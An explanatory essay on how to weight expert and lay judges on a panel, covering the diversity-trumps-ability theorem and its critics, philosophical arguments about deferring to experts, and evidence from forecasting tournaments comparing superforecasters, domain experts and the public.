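Solver 1 is the best, with an average of 0.75 against 0.69 for each of the others. Starting from a or b, any number of copies of it would still stop at b. Solvers 1 and 2 together can go from a to b to c to d, so they always find the best answer. If we assume that the best solver sometimes fails and that the full set never does, almost nothing is left to prove. The published proof uses probability theory mainly to guarantee that a large enough random team includes every solver it needs.

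He is right about the theorem, but his example supports Hong and Page's idea more than he allows. He writes that a team without solver 1 could not outperform it here, but solvers 2 and 3 together get to c from any of the first three answers and average 0.81, compared with solver 1's 0.75. Two weaker solvers that get stuck in different places can therefore beat a stronger one. The theorem doesn't show how often this happens among real people.

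The theorem also doesn't explain the simulation. Thompson points out that when no solver can see more than 20 positions ahead, all of them are likely to get stuck at the second-highest point on the ring. The theorem's assumptions rule this out. Under those assumptions, a large enough random team would always find the best answer, but Grim and colleagues' random teams fell about five points short of the maximum. According to Grim and colleagues, Daniel Kuehn replied in 2017 that, apart from the missing condition on ties, Thompson's criticisms do little to undermine the way political theorists use the result. Grim and colleagues themselves treat the simulation as the main evidence for the result.

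### Randomness or coverage

Thompson reproduced the simulation's result but attributes it to randomness rather than diversity. In some computing problems, such as testing whether a number is prime, algorithms that make random choices often do better than those that don't. She also built teams with the highest possible diversity by Hong and Page's own measure, and all of them did worse than the median of 200 random teams.

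That measure compares two search rules place by place, so the rules (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) count as completely different even though they contain the same steps. The philosopher Daniel Singer, one of Grim's co-authors, replied in 2019 that on other measures diverse teams clearly beat random ones. Grim and colleagues found the same in their simulations when they built teams to cover as many step lengths as possible.

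Thompson's printed lists of solvers support Singer. Her ten best solvers use 10 of the 20 step lengths between them, while her sample of ten random solvers uses 19. Hong and Page's measure of diversity barely reflects this difference. It gives the best solvers 120 points and the random ones 131, and a team could get the maximum of 135 with only ten step lengths. So the random teams probably win because their members check more places, which is a kind of diversity, but not the kind Hong and Page measured.

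### Smoother problems

Grim and colleagues accept the simulation's result but deny that its "best" solvers are experts. On a random ring, the height of one position doesn't predict the height of the next, so a rule that does well on one ring is no more likely than any other to do well on another ring. The top solvers are therefore merely lucky, whereas someone expert at judging the fuel economy of this year's cars should also be good at judging next year's.

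To model problems with more structure, they set random heights only at every few positions and joined them with straight slopes. The smoothing factor is the average distance between the random heights. Above a factor of 4, the team of the nine best solvers beats the random team. At a factor of 6, about 99 per cent of the best solvers have both a step of 1, for climbing slopes, and a step of 12, for jumping over valleys. A solver's score on one ring now helps to predict its score on another, so it makes sense to speak of expertise. But the team of the best solvers wins by only 0.760 to 0.756, out of a possible 1.

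As the smoothing factor rises, some solvers become dependably better across problems before teams of the best solvers start to beat random teams. At a factor of 1, 99.9 per cent of the best rules already include a step of 1, but random teams stay ahead until the factor reaches about 4.

The maximum step size also matters. At a smoothing factor of 8, the able team wins when steps go up to 12, but the random team wins when they go up to 24. Random teams also do better when they are larger, and when all members search from the same position at once and the team adopts the highest value any member finds. Teams that mix top solvers with random ones often beat teams made up of only one kind.

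No organiser could measure the smoothing factor of a real problem. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* (Reijula and Kuorikoski, 2022) replicates the models and concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models provide no reliable evidence of when. Research on real groups is also mixed. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* reports that, in earlier work, diversity mattered more when people estimated a quantity, while ability tended to matter more when they solved hard technical problems.

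### Page's identity for averages

Page has a separate result about averaging numerical guesses, and advocates of diversity often cite it alongside the theorem. If m is the mean of n guesses xᵢ and t is the truth, then

(m − t)² = (1/n) Σ(xᵢ − t)² − (1/n) Σ(xᵢ − m)²

In words, the crowd's squared error equals the average individual squared error minus the diversity of the guesses, where diversity is their average squared distance from the crowd's mean. Here are three possible crowds guessing the weight of Galton's ox, which was 1,197 lb:

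| Guesses (lb) | Mean (lb) | Average individual squared error | Diversity | Crowd's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,177, 1,207, 1,237 | 1,207 | 700 | 600 | 100 |
| 1,147, 1,207, 1,267 | 1,207 | 2,500 | 2,400 | 100 |
| 1,177, 1,207, 1,297 | 1,227 | 3,500 | 2,600 | 900 |

Increasing diversity does not necessarily make a crowd more accurate, even though the equation subtracts diversity, because the same guesses also determine the average individual error. The second crowd has four times the diversity of the first but is no more accurate, because the extra diversity is matched by an equal increase in average individual error. The third crowd is even more diverse, and its squared error is nine times the first crowd's.

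Diversity helps when it doesn't make individual guesses less accurate on average. If two visitors each guess 20 lb too high, replacing one of them with someone who guesses 20 lb too low leaves the average individual error unchanged and makes the mean exactly right. But merely recruiting people who guess more wildly doesn't help the organiser.

### Landemore's case for rule by the many

The political theorist Hélène Landemore uses both results to argue for democracy, in passages Romaniega quotes at length. She takes from Hong and Page the premise that differences in how people think matter more to a group's success than its members' ability. She adds that nobody can predict which problems a country will face, so nobody can know in advance whose way of thinking it will need, and the easiest way to have the right mix is to include everyone. She concludes that open deliberation followed by majority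 rule should produce better decisions than rule by a knowledgeable few, and that where not everybody can take part, randomly selected representatives should replace elected ones. She thinks uninformed participants do no harm, because deliberation weeds out bad arguments and at worst takes longer.

Landemore's point about uncertainty is good and doesn't depend on the theorem, but her premise about ability does, and the theorem can't support it. She says that a random group of people who think differently will do better than "a bunch of Einsteins". Romaniega replies that this holds only because the theorem assumes that a bunch of Einsteins working together does no better than one. He also objects to her claim, based on Page's identity, that a unit of extra diversity reduces the crowd's error as much as a unit of extra ability, because this is true only if the other term stays fixed.

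The model also assumes that solvers weed out bad arguments. Every solver recognises a better answer on seeing it and never accepts a worse one. Romaniega changed this assumption so that members could contradict each other and reach deadlock, and proved that an able team with little diversity then beats a diverse team with slightly less ability. He considers his assumptions more plausible than the original ones, though he doesn't claim that his theorem has any social content. The theorem does show how much the conclusion depends on the modeller's assumptions. He also notes that under the original assumptions a large random team always agrees unanimously on the best answer, while Landemore herself writes that deliberation rarely produces unanimity.

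Landemore could still be right that everyone should have a vote, for instance on grounds of political equality. In *Collective Wisdom*, Farrell (2011) used Page's result to argue against looking to experts, but he admitted that Page assumes away many of the difficulties of combining what different people know.

### Choosing members for a panel

The model fits panels that search for something and can recognise it when they find it, such as a team looking for prompts that make a chatbot give dangerous instructions. Members of such a team can check each other's finds and build on them. If the team already has two strong testers who use the same methods, the third place should probably go to someone who would search in different places, even if another tester like the first two would score higher alone. Track records deserve more weight on a small team facing problems much like earlier ones.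 When problems have little in common, picking past winners may be worse than picking at random, because the winners will be similar to each other and no longer especially good at the new problems.

On a panel that votes on whether a chatbot's answer is safe, the others can outvote a member who finds a better answer, whereas in the ring model she would move the whole team to it. Every solver in the model can also recognise a better answer, an ability that Shekar and colleagues' lay participants may have lacked, since they mostly accepted the answers that physicians had marked as inaccurate. The model's random solvers don't represent lay people, because they come from the same pool as the best solvers. And because solvers don't vote, the model can't show how much an expert's vote should count.

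"Diversity" in the model also has a narrower meaning than in most discussions of who should sit on a panel. According to *Diverse group is the best solution for problem-solving tasks*, a University of Michigan press release about the 2004 paper, it refers to how people represent a problem and try to solve it, not necessarily to race, gender, age or life experience. Balancing a panel on those characteristics may also bring in different ways of thinking, but the organiser would have to test for that separately.

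## Philosophical arguments for and against deferring to experts

Log-odds weights are only useful to an organiser who knows how accurate each judge is. Philosophers have mostly studied people who know less than this and must decide whether to adopt an expert's judgement without being able to check her reasons. For example, a parent who doesn't know that fever in a young baby is an emergency must decide whether to believe a physician who calls a chatbot's advice unsafe. Lackey (2018) reports in *Experts and Peer Disagreement* that the philosopher John Hardwig thought the rational course for a lay person is sometimes to refuse to think for himself.

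### Treating someone as an expert

Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, gives an exact definition of complete deference. A lay person treats a weather forecaster as an expert if, given that her probability of rain is 60 per cent, his is 60 per cent too, and the same goes for any other forecast she might make. If P stands for his probabilities and P′ for hers, then for any claim H

P(H | the expert has P′) = P′(H)

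where the vertical bar means "given that".

Someone who defers in this way trusts both the expert's information and her judgement, meaning the way she gets from information to a conclusion. A drunk forecaster may have good information and bad judgement. A sober one may lack information. Elga imagines a man who has been secretly seeding the clouds while the forecaster, who doesn't know this, puts the chance of rain at 5 per cent. He shouldn't adopt her figure. He should adopt the figure she would give if she knew about the seeding:

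P(H | the expert has P′) = P′(H | X)

Here X is whatever he knows and she doesn't. Elga calls an adviser whom one treats like this a guru.

Lay judges on a panel can easily have relevant information that an expert lacks. Suppose a physician has read only a parent's last message to a chatbot, and thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the chatbot's advice about a feverish child is safe. A lay judge has read the whole conversation and noticed that the child is seven weeks old. If the physician would say 5 per cent on hearing this, the lay judge should say 5 per cent too. He probably can't work out her new figure himself, so the simplest solution is to tell her the child's age. An organiser should therefore circulate facts like this before anyone votes, while keeping the judges' opinions private.

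Elga thinks complete deference is rarely reasonable, even when the expert has all the information. For example, if a weather forecaster were confident that it would rain eggplants tomorrow, her listeners should conclude that she was crazy. People also shouldn't be certain that they can pick good advisers.

Deferring to two experts can be logically inconsistent. In *No One Can Serve Two Epistemic Masters*, Gallow considers a listener who wants to adopt Al's forecast if he learns only Al's, Bert's if he learns only Bert's, and a weighted average if he learns both. Gallow proves that nobody with consistent probabilities can do this unless he is certain that Al and Bert will agree.

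Suppose that Al and Bert each give the probability of rain as either 1/3 or 2/3, and a listener adopts the average of their forecasts. When Al says 1/3, the average is 1/3 if Bert agrees and higher if he doesn't. If there is any chance that Bert disagrees, the listener's probability of rain given Al's forecast alone must be more than 1/3, so the listener isn't deferring to Al.

In the general proof, a and b are Al's and Bert's forecasts, with weights α and β that add up to 1. If the listener defers to Al, the probability of rain given his forecast alone is a. Under the averaging rule, it is αa + βE(b | a), where E(b | a) is the forecast the listener expects from Bert given Al's. The two values are equal only if E(b | a) = a, and the same reasoning about Bert gives E(a | b) = b. Then E(ab) = E(a²) = E(b²), so the expected value of (a − b)² is zero and the forecasts never differ.

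Wroński and Gyenis (2024), in *How to Serve Two Epistemic Masters*, extend the result to any rule that always gives a value strictly between two differing forecasts, as long as each expert has a finite number of possible forecasts. They also show that multiplying the experts' odds can avoid this problem. In their example, a child has eaten a cookie that may have had a peanut butter filling. One teacher remembers only its colour, and puts the chance of peanut butter at 60 per cent if it was black and 40 per cent if it was white. Another remembers only its shape, and puts the chance at 70 per cent if it was round and 30 per cent if it was square. For a round black cookie, the plain average is 65 per cent, while multiplying the odds gives 1.5 × 2.33, or 3.5 to 1, which is 78 per cent. A parent who multiplies the odds can fully trust either teacher when hearing from her alone.

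Log-odds weights also rely on multiplying odds, which suits the teachers because they have separate evidence. It would be a mistake with two physicians who have read the same answer and learned the same rule. If the physicians seldom disagree, an organiser who averages their probabilities can still come close to trusting both. In one of Wroński and Gyenis's examples, the experts differ 4 per cent of the time, and a listener who trusts one of them completely can trust the other to within 0.2 percentage points.

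### Replacing one's reasons or adding to them

On the pre-emption view, an expert's judgement replaces the lay person's own reasons. Joseph Raz developed the idea for political authority in *The Morality of Freedom*, and Linda Zagzebski applied it to belief in *Epistemic Authority* (2012). Her model is a driver who stops at a red light because the law requires it. The driver knows she is in a hurry but doesn't weigh that against the law. According to the review of *Epistemic Authority* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Zagzebski adds that if the authority had believed the opposite, one would have had reason to believe the opposite too. Zagzebski considers this compatible with intellectual autonomy, because people rely on their own conscientious judgement to decide whom to trust.

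*The Morality of Freedom* supports pre-emption with an argument about track records. If a lay judge is right 60 per cent of the time and a physician 80 per cent, with independent errors, they will typically disagree on about 44 out of 100 answers. The physician will be right on about 32 of those and the lay judge on about 12. The lay judge will be right 80 times if he always adopts the physician's view. Compared with that, sticking to his own view in a random quarter of their disagreements gains him 3 correct answers and loses him 8, for a total of 75.

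Zagzebski compares this with experiments in which a light flashes green 75 per cent of the time and subjects predict each flash. Rats always choose green and are right 75 per cent of the time. People tend to choose green on 75 per cent of trials, so they are right 62.5 per cent of the time.

Lackey replies that following an expert every time doesn't require anyone to set their own reasons aside. The lay judge could treat the physician's word as evidence so strong that it always outweighs his own. Lackey also thinks the judge can do better than the rats by following the physician except when her claim is highly doubtful. If he keeps his own view in 4 of the 44 disagreements and is right in 3, his total rises from 80 to 82. If he is right in only 1, it falls to 78.

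A layperson who is right in just 27 per cent of his disagreements with experts will improve his accuracy by holding out only if he can pick out cases in which he is right more than half the time. A feeling that the expert view is absurd may not be enough to identify those cases. Many parents, for example, would once have thought it reckless to give peanut products to babies at risk of peanut allergy, but doctors now often recommend it.

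Weighing the evidence produces slightly better probabilities than pre-emption, with a Brier score of 0.156 instead of 0.160. If the lay judge disagrees with the physician, the chance that the physician is right is 73 per cent, and if he agrees it is 86 per cent. Under pre-emption he would say 80 per cent in both cases. Both methods still lead him to the physician's verdict every time.

The two views differ more clearly in the case of the seven-week-old baby. If the lay judge sets aside all his own reasons, he has to ignore the child's age and call the advice safe. Zagzebski answers cases like this with the example of a doctor who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour. The patient would trust his belief that this was wrong more than his belief that the doctor was a good guide, so the doctor would lose her authority. Lackey objects that the patient can notice the problem only by comparing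 the doctor's advice with what he already knows, which is weighing evidence. Her objection seems right. *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* argues for a middle position, on which people should neither always replace their own reasons with an authority's nor always add the authority's reasons to their own.

Lackey has other objections to pre-emption. Someone raised among white supremacists could conscientiously judge that the group's teachings will survive his own reflection, since the group has shaped how he reflects. And someone who loses faith in an authority may have no evidence of his own to fall back on, because he never needed to collect any. *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief* (2014) accepts that authorities give pre-emptive reasons but denies that Raz's justification for obeying a government carries over to belief.

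Lackey's alternative is to treat experts as advisers, as a jury treats expert witnesses. Good advisers explain clearly, listen and answer questions, and she argues that lay people can recognise these qualities even when they can't tell who is right. The qualities may help someone choose a person to learn from, but they are weak evidence of accuracy, since a chatbot can also be clear and patient when it is wrong.

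When lay judges on a panel adopt the physician's view before voting, each becomes more accurate, but their votes then add nothing to hers. The panel may therefore be less accurate than if the lay judges had voted on their own views.

### Choosing between rival experts

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can choose between two experts who contradict each other. He suggests five sources of evidence: the two experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with each, other experts' appraisals of the two (including credentials), the two experts' own interests and biases, and their track records.

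A novice usually can't check an expert's premises, which Goldman calls esoteric. The novice can still notice that one expert answers every objection while a rival leaves several unanswered, and infer that the first probably knows more. Goldman warns that quick, smooth replies are poor evidence, because coaching can produce them. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more sceptical about novices' chances of reaching a better justified judgement when experts conflict. An organiser can make some use of arguments by asking experts for claims that a lay person can check, such as whether a medical guideline contains the rule that a physician attributes to it.

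Counting the experts on each side is tempting, but a guru with a thousand slavish followers provides no more evidence than the guru alone. Goldman uses Bayes' rule to show when agreement counts. If experts X and Y both accept a claim H, the odds on H change by a factor of

[P(X accepts H | H) / P(X accepts H | not H)] × [P(Y accepts H | X accepts H, and H) / P(Y accepts H | X accepts H, and not H)]

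If X is a physician who is right 80 per cent of the time, the first bracket is 4. If Y repeats whatever she says, the second bracket is 1 and his agreement adds nothing. The same is true if he accepts her view 90 per cent of the time whether she is right or wrong, because the second bracket is then 0.9/0.9. If he accepts it 90 per cent of the time when she is right but only 45 per cent when she is wrong, the second bracket is 2 and their agreement multiplies the odds by 8.

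The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that novices may assume experts are independent until they learn otherwise. Goldman disagrees, because people in the same field have often learned from the same third person. He adds that even if creationist scientists outnumbered evolutionary ones, a novice should not side with the creationists, partly because they depend more on their opinion leaders. An organiser can prevent copying by collecting judgements separately, but this doesn't remove the influence of shared training.

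Goldman regards credentials as another form of agreement, since the people who award a degree are certifying that its holder has mastered what they consider fundamental. If they are wrong, the holder has been certified for learning their mistakes. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, goes further, arguing that experts have much the same cognitive biases as novices and that their judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true. Even if he is right about uncertain judgements, a physician who has learned the rule about fever in young babies knows something that most lay people don't. Credentials are easy to check and useful for drawing up a shortlist, but the organiser can't work out from them how much weight to give anyone.

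Experts' interests are often easy to discover too. Goldman cites a 1999 study in which 38 per cent of non-profit-funded reports on new cancer drugs reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those funded by drug companies. Companies may also have chosen to fund studies of more promising drugs, so the gap doesn't measure bias exactly. An organiser can ask experts to declare their interests and hide which answers came from a chatbot. A bias that a whole profession shares is much harder for an outsider to see.

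Goldman thinks track records may be the best source of evidence. Lay people can check some of an expert's answers themselves, because an esoteric claim can become easy to check later. In 2001 hardly anyone could say whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to look up and see. Similarly, a car owner who can't diagnose a fault can tell whether the mechanic's repair worked. Experts who have proved themselves in this way can then vouch for others. Goldman admits that jurors can't look up a witness's record, but an organiser can create a track record by asking seed questions.

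The correct answers to those questions must come from a source independent of the experts being tested. Elga imagines two friends who judge a long series of horse races without hearing the results. If one of them were 70 per cent confident of being right each time they disagreed, he would eventually become almost certain that he was the better judge, which is absurd because he never learned who won. Using physicians' own answers as the answer key has the same flaw. An organiser without independent answers has little basis for giving one qualified expert much more weight than another.

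### Expertise about values

Nobody can build a track record of this kind on value questions, and some philosophers doubt that there are any experts on them. Bernard Williams, whom Lackey quotes, wrote that there are "notoriously, no ethical experts". If there were, he argued, a student who understood a professor's moral conclusion but not the reasoning might have grounds to accept it on the professor's authority, and he presumed that nobody believes this. Sarah McGrath argues more narrowly that there is no uncontroversial way to check who gets moral questions right. Moral experts could still exist, in Michael Cholbi's sense of people who reliably give correct moral advice, but an organiser would not know whom to choose.

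Deferring on a moral question can still make sense. Lackey describes someone who knows that he is bad at recognising sexism and that his colleague is very good at it. His own reasoning may be biased, so he would do better to take her word. He presumably knows she is good at it because he has come to agree with her about earlier cases, but only people who share their standards would accept those cases as a track record.

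Elga's account of disagreement uses the example of Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion. Ann considers Beth intelligent and well informed, but thinks she is wrong about souls, rights and the treatment of terminally ill infants, and so expects her to be wrong about abortion too. This suggests that an organiser who tried to rate ethicists would judge them in the same way, and so give the most weight to those who shared her values.

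Ethicists do know what arguments and evidence bear on a dispute, which Goldman calls its secondary questions. Lackey points out that hospital ethics consultants mostly help doctors and families think through their options and seldom tell them what to do. This is a good reason to have an ethicist brief a panel, but not to give her extra votes.

Fileva warns in *What Do Experts Know?* that expert opinions frequently contain values from outside the expert's domain. Specialists often leave these values unstated. A verdict of "unsafe", for example, mixes fact and value, so an organiser could ask physicians only for the chance of harm and have the whole panel decide what chance is acceptable.

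In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund grants that political questions can have correct answers and that some people know them better than others, but he denies that this gives those people a right to rule. He calls the inference from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy. For example, a patient may refuse an operation even if the surgeon is right that he needs it. Estlund thinks political authority needs a justification acceptable from all reasonable points of view, and reasonable people disagree about who the moral experts are. His argument limits who may decide, so it gives no reason to ignore experts' advice.

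Jason Brennan replies in *Against Democracy* (2016) that incompetence can be a reason to deny someone power over others, even if knowledge gives no one a right to rule. A defendant can object to a jury that ignored the evidence, and Brennan thinks citizens can object to an incompetent electorate on similar grounds. One option he suggests is giving extra votes to people who show more political knowledge, much as John Stuart Mill proposed extra votes for the educated in 1861. Landemore would instead include everyone, because nobody can predict whose way of thinking will help solve a given problem.

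The most serious problem for weighted voting is that knowledgeable people are unrepresentative of the population. In many countries they are richer than average and more likely to belong to the ethnic majority. Estlund argues that they may share biases, possibly hard to detect, that do more harm than their knowledge does good. Increasing the number of knowledgeable voters wouldn't remove such biases.

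Brennan answers that people mostly vote for what they think is good for the country rather than their own group, and that poorly informed voters may not know which policies would help them. He also suggests collecting everyone's preferences, test scores and demographic details, then estimating how the same population would vote if it were fully informed. This would correct for differences in income or race, but only if poor people who score well think as other poor people would after learning more. That may not hold, because those who score well may differ in ways the survey didn't measure.

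For a panel, Brennan's argument supports excluding judges who don't understand the question, or training them first. It is a weaker argument for giving specialists extra votes once everyone is competent, and an organiser who did so would also have to answer Estlund's objection.

### Conditions for justified deference

Together, these arguments support giving an expert all the weight only if every condition below holds. If the expert is more accurate than the other judges but another condition fails, the organiser may still have reason to give her extra weight.

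- The question has a correct answer that doesn't depend on what anyone prefers.
- Evidence that doesn't come from the expert's own verdicts shows that she is more accurate than the other judges on similar questions.
- She has every relevant fact that the other judges have.
- She has no interest or known bias that favours one answer.
- No comparably accurate expert disagrees with her.
- The other judges' independent evidence, taken together, is too weak to outweigh hers.

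## Forecasting tournaments

In a forecasting tournament, many people give probabilities for the same future events, and the organiser scores their forecasts once the outcomes are known. Each entrant builds up a track record that doesn't depend on what other experts think of them, which is the kind of evidence Goldman valued most. Tournaments also gave rise to the popular belief that gifted amateurs predict better than professionals, but the evidence for that belief is weaker than its popularity suggests.

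### Tetlock's experts

In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that eminent analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). He began collecting forecasts that later events would prove right or wrong. His book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) covers about 28,000 predictions by 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. A typical question had three possible outcomes, such as a country's growth speeding up, slowing down or staying about the same.

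Harford repeats the well-known finding that Tetlock's experts did no better than a chimpanzee throwing darts, meaning a forecaster who gives every outcome the same probability. Simple statistical rules, such as assuming that a recent trend will continue, did better than the experts. Experts forecasting outside their own field were about as accurate as specialists in the field being forecast. Undergraduates who had read short briefings did clearly worse than the experts.

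The students, the only lay judges in these comparisons, did worse than the experts. Those who matched the specialists were other experts with years of general training in politics or economics. The book therefore suggests that deep knowledge of one country adds little accuracy for someone who already knows a fair amount about politics. This is a reason to doubt that regional specialists deserve extra weight and to consult a statistical rule, but not to prefer lay judges.

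The book also doesn't cover superforecasters, because Tetlock hadn't yet identified any. In *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022), the forum users technicalities and Misha_Yagudin and the research consultancy Arb reviewed every study they could find that compared skilled generalists with experts. Misha_Yagudin thought Tetlock's book didn't fit their purposes because no skilled amateurs were known at the time.

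### Superforecasters and intelligence analysts

In 2011 IARPA, a research agency that serves the US intelligence services, started a tournament to find better ways of predicting world events. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers entered the Good Judgment Project, a team with thousands of volunteer forecasters. Each year the project named its most accurate 2 per cent "superforecasters" and had them work in teams.

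The superforecasters' scores improved the following year. If they had merely been lucky, their scores should have fallen back towards the average, so the improvement suggests real skill, although working in a strong team probably helped too. In a 2015 paper described in the Hindustan Times article *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead could distinguish events that would happen from those that wouldn't as reliably as regular forecasters could at 60 days.

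The most famous claim about superforecasters is that they were 30 per cent more accurate than intelligence analysts with access to classified information. Somebody leaked a version of the result to the columnist David Ignatius, and Mellers and colleagues repeated it in a 2017 paper. The claim comes from a comparison by Goldstein and colleagues on 139 geopolitical questions, but technicalities and colleagues show that the study found something different.

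The analysts made their forecasts on a classified prediction market. Traders in such a market buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as the group's probability. Goldstein and colleagues compared the analysts' market with several ways of combining the volunteers' forecasts:

| How the volunteers' forecasts were combined | Accuracy compared with the analysts' market |
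|---|---|
| Weighted and sharpened pool | About 30 per cent better |
| Prediction market | About the same |
| Plain average | Notably worse |

The winning pool drew on thousands of regular forecasters and a few dozen superforecasters. A representative of Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, later confirmed that the study had no pool made up only of superforecasters. The study therefore can't show how superforecasters compare with analysts.

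The method that beat the analysts pooled the latest forecasts from selected volunteers, giving more weight to volunteers with better past accuracy, more expertise and a more promising psychological profile. It then moved the combined forecast closer to 0 or 1.

Sharpening can greatly improve a forecast without any new information. If forecasters hold different pieces of evidence, each is right to be cautious, but their average is too cautious given all the evidence the group holds. Suppose the average is 70 per cent, or odds of 2.33 to 1. Squaring the odds gives 5.44 to 1, or 84 per cent. If events like this happen 84 per cent of the time, the expected Brier score falls from 0.152 to 0.131, an improvement of about 14 per cent. If the forecasters all have the same evidence, though, sharpening will make their combined forecast overconfident.

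Goldstein and colleagues picked the winning method after seeing the results, which slightly favours that method. They replied that several of the project's other methods were within 2 per cent of it. A more serious problem is that the analysts' forecasts had no comparable treatment. Few people can trade on a classified market, so there are few trades and the price may be a poor summary of what the analysts know.

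The fairest of the three comparisons, between the two markets, was a tie. That is still impressive for volunteers without access to secrets. But people who volunteer to forecast world events for months are more interested in current affairs than most, so an organiser can learn little from the tie about lay judges picked at random.

The analysts may not have been experts on the questions either. In the comments on technicalities and colleagues' review, a co-author of a white paper on geopolitical forecasting points out that analysts specialise, while the tournament's questions covered the whole world. An analyst who knows the politics of the Horn of Africa might have been predicting the price of the rouble, perhaps as a break from work. He thinks forecasting platforms are promising less for beating experts than for identifying them more reliably than a PhD does.

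Other researchers tried to score the intelligence services' written reports. Reports seldom contain probabilities, so readers estimated the probability that each report implied and also gave their own forecasts. There seem to have been only five readers, and their average Brier scores for the same kind of task ranged from 0.145 to 0.362. The reports looked more accurate when the reader was a better forecaster, with a correlation of 0.98 between the reader's own score and the score they produced for the reports. This suggests that the readers were partly reading their own opinions into the reports. An expert who writes "a serious possibility" can't build up a track record until somebody turns the phrase into a number, and it is better for the expert to do this than a reader.

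### Forecasting disease

Diseases are a better subject for this comparison because health professionals are experts on the questions. In the best study that technicalities and colleagues found, forecasters and health professionals performed about equally well. In an unpublished extension of work by Sell and colleagues, a crowd of forecasters was about 3 per cent more accurate than a crowd of experts. This was the only study in the review to compare the combined forecasts of each group.

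A 3 per cent advantage in one unpublished analysis is too small to justify giving generalists more weight than epidemiologists. It does suggest that an organiser who can't find enough epidemiologists could use experienced forecasters, though she couldn't assume the same of members of the public with no forecasting experience.

Most of the other studies in the review had either too few experts to form a good average or experts with aims other than accuracy. A public health official, for example, may reasonably overstate the chance of an epidemic, because failing to warn of a real one would lead to more deaths than a false alarm. Her published predictions would then score badly even if her private estimates were excellent. This is another reason to ask experts only for a probability and let the whole panel decide whether to act.

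The reviewers also gave a one-in-three chance that expertise, some basic training and a willingness to forecast regularly are enough to match the best forecasters. They gave a 40 per cent chance that expertise is a significant advantage in machine learning, where forecasters may need to understand the technology before they can predict it. A larger tournament later that year included questions on this subject.

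### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is chief scientist, ran a tournament on threats to humanity. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts in fields such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They answered 172 questions and tried to persuade one another to change their forecasts. According to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 38 of the questions had resolved by mid-2025.

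On those questions, superforecasters and experts working within their own fields were almost equally accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations (a measure of how widely individual scores varied), which is small enough to be due to chance. Well-educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, about level with a participant at the 3rd percentile.

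This is the clearest result in favour of discounting lay forecasts on technical subjects. But it compares individuals, and pooling forecasts might have narrowed the gap. Taking the median of participants' forecasts on each question improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual forecasts. If pooling had helped the public by the same amount, their median would still have been about 0.8 standard deviations below a typical individual participant. Pooling could have helped the public more if their errors were mostly random, but not if they shared the same misconceptions.

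Individual experts and superforecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. There was weak evidence that the participants' median forecasts beat the no-change rule, but they didn't beat trend extrapolation. The questions favoured these rules, since many were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Even so, an organiser should probably check what a trend line predicts before she pays anyone, and then ask the panel what would make this case different.

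Trends in AI were steeper. Four questions covered scores on three tests of language models and the date when an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. An AI system reached that standard in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to what occurred.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
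| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold standard at the Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The outcomes surprised both groups, the superforecasters much more so. If the four outcomes were independent, Bayes' rule would favour the experts' forecasts over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1. But someone who underestimates progress in AI will tend to get all four wrong. With a correlation of 0.7, for instance, four questions provide only about as much evidence as 1.3 independent ones. The result is still evidence that AI experts knew something superforecasters didn't, but it is much weaker than four independent outcomes would be.

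Experts predicted climate technology less accurately than superforecasters did. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median prediction was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air removed 10,000 tonnes that year. The superforecasters' median prediction was 320,000 tonnes and the experts' was 600,000.

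Experts therefore expected faster technological change than superforecasters in both fields. Their forecasts were more accurate than the superforecasters' when change came quickly and less accurate when it didn't. AI experts may have understood their field better than outsiders did, while climate experts were unlucky. Alternatively, people who devote their careers to a technology may tend to expect a lot from it, a shared bias that looks like insight whenever the technology does well. Two fields aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

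An organiser choosing in advance would have had no good reason to defer to either group. Equal weighting would have given the AI outcomes a probability of about 17 per cent, which was less accurate than the experts' forecast but more accurate than the superforecasters' much lower one. It would also have produced a smaller error on hydrogen than the experts made.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

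The Forecasting Research Institute started a larger study of AI forecasts in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, technologists and the general public. The panel (LEAP) has more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The institute weights the public group's answers to match the US population. However, most of this group had been especially engaged participants in earlier research, so they may still know more about AI, or care more about forecasting, than the average American.

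In the first three waves of questions, the median member of the public predicted less AI progress than the median expert in 71 per cent of comparisons and more in 21 per cent. For example, the median expert thought generative AI would assist with 18 per cent of US working hours in 2030, while the public's median was 10 per cent. Superforecasters mostly agreed with experts, and where they didn't, the experts usually expected more progress.

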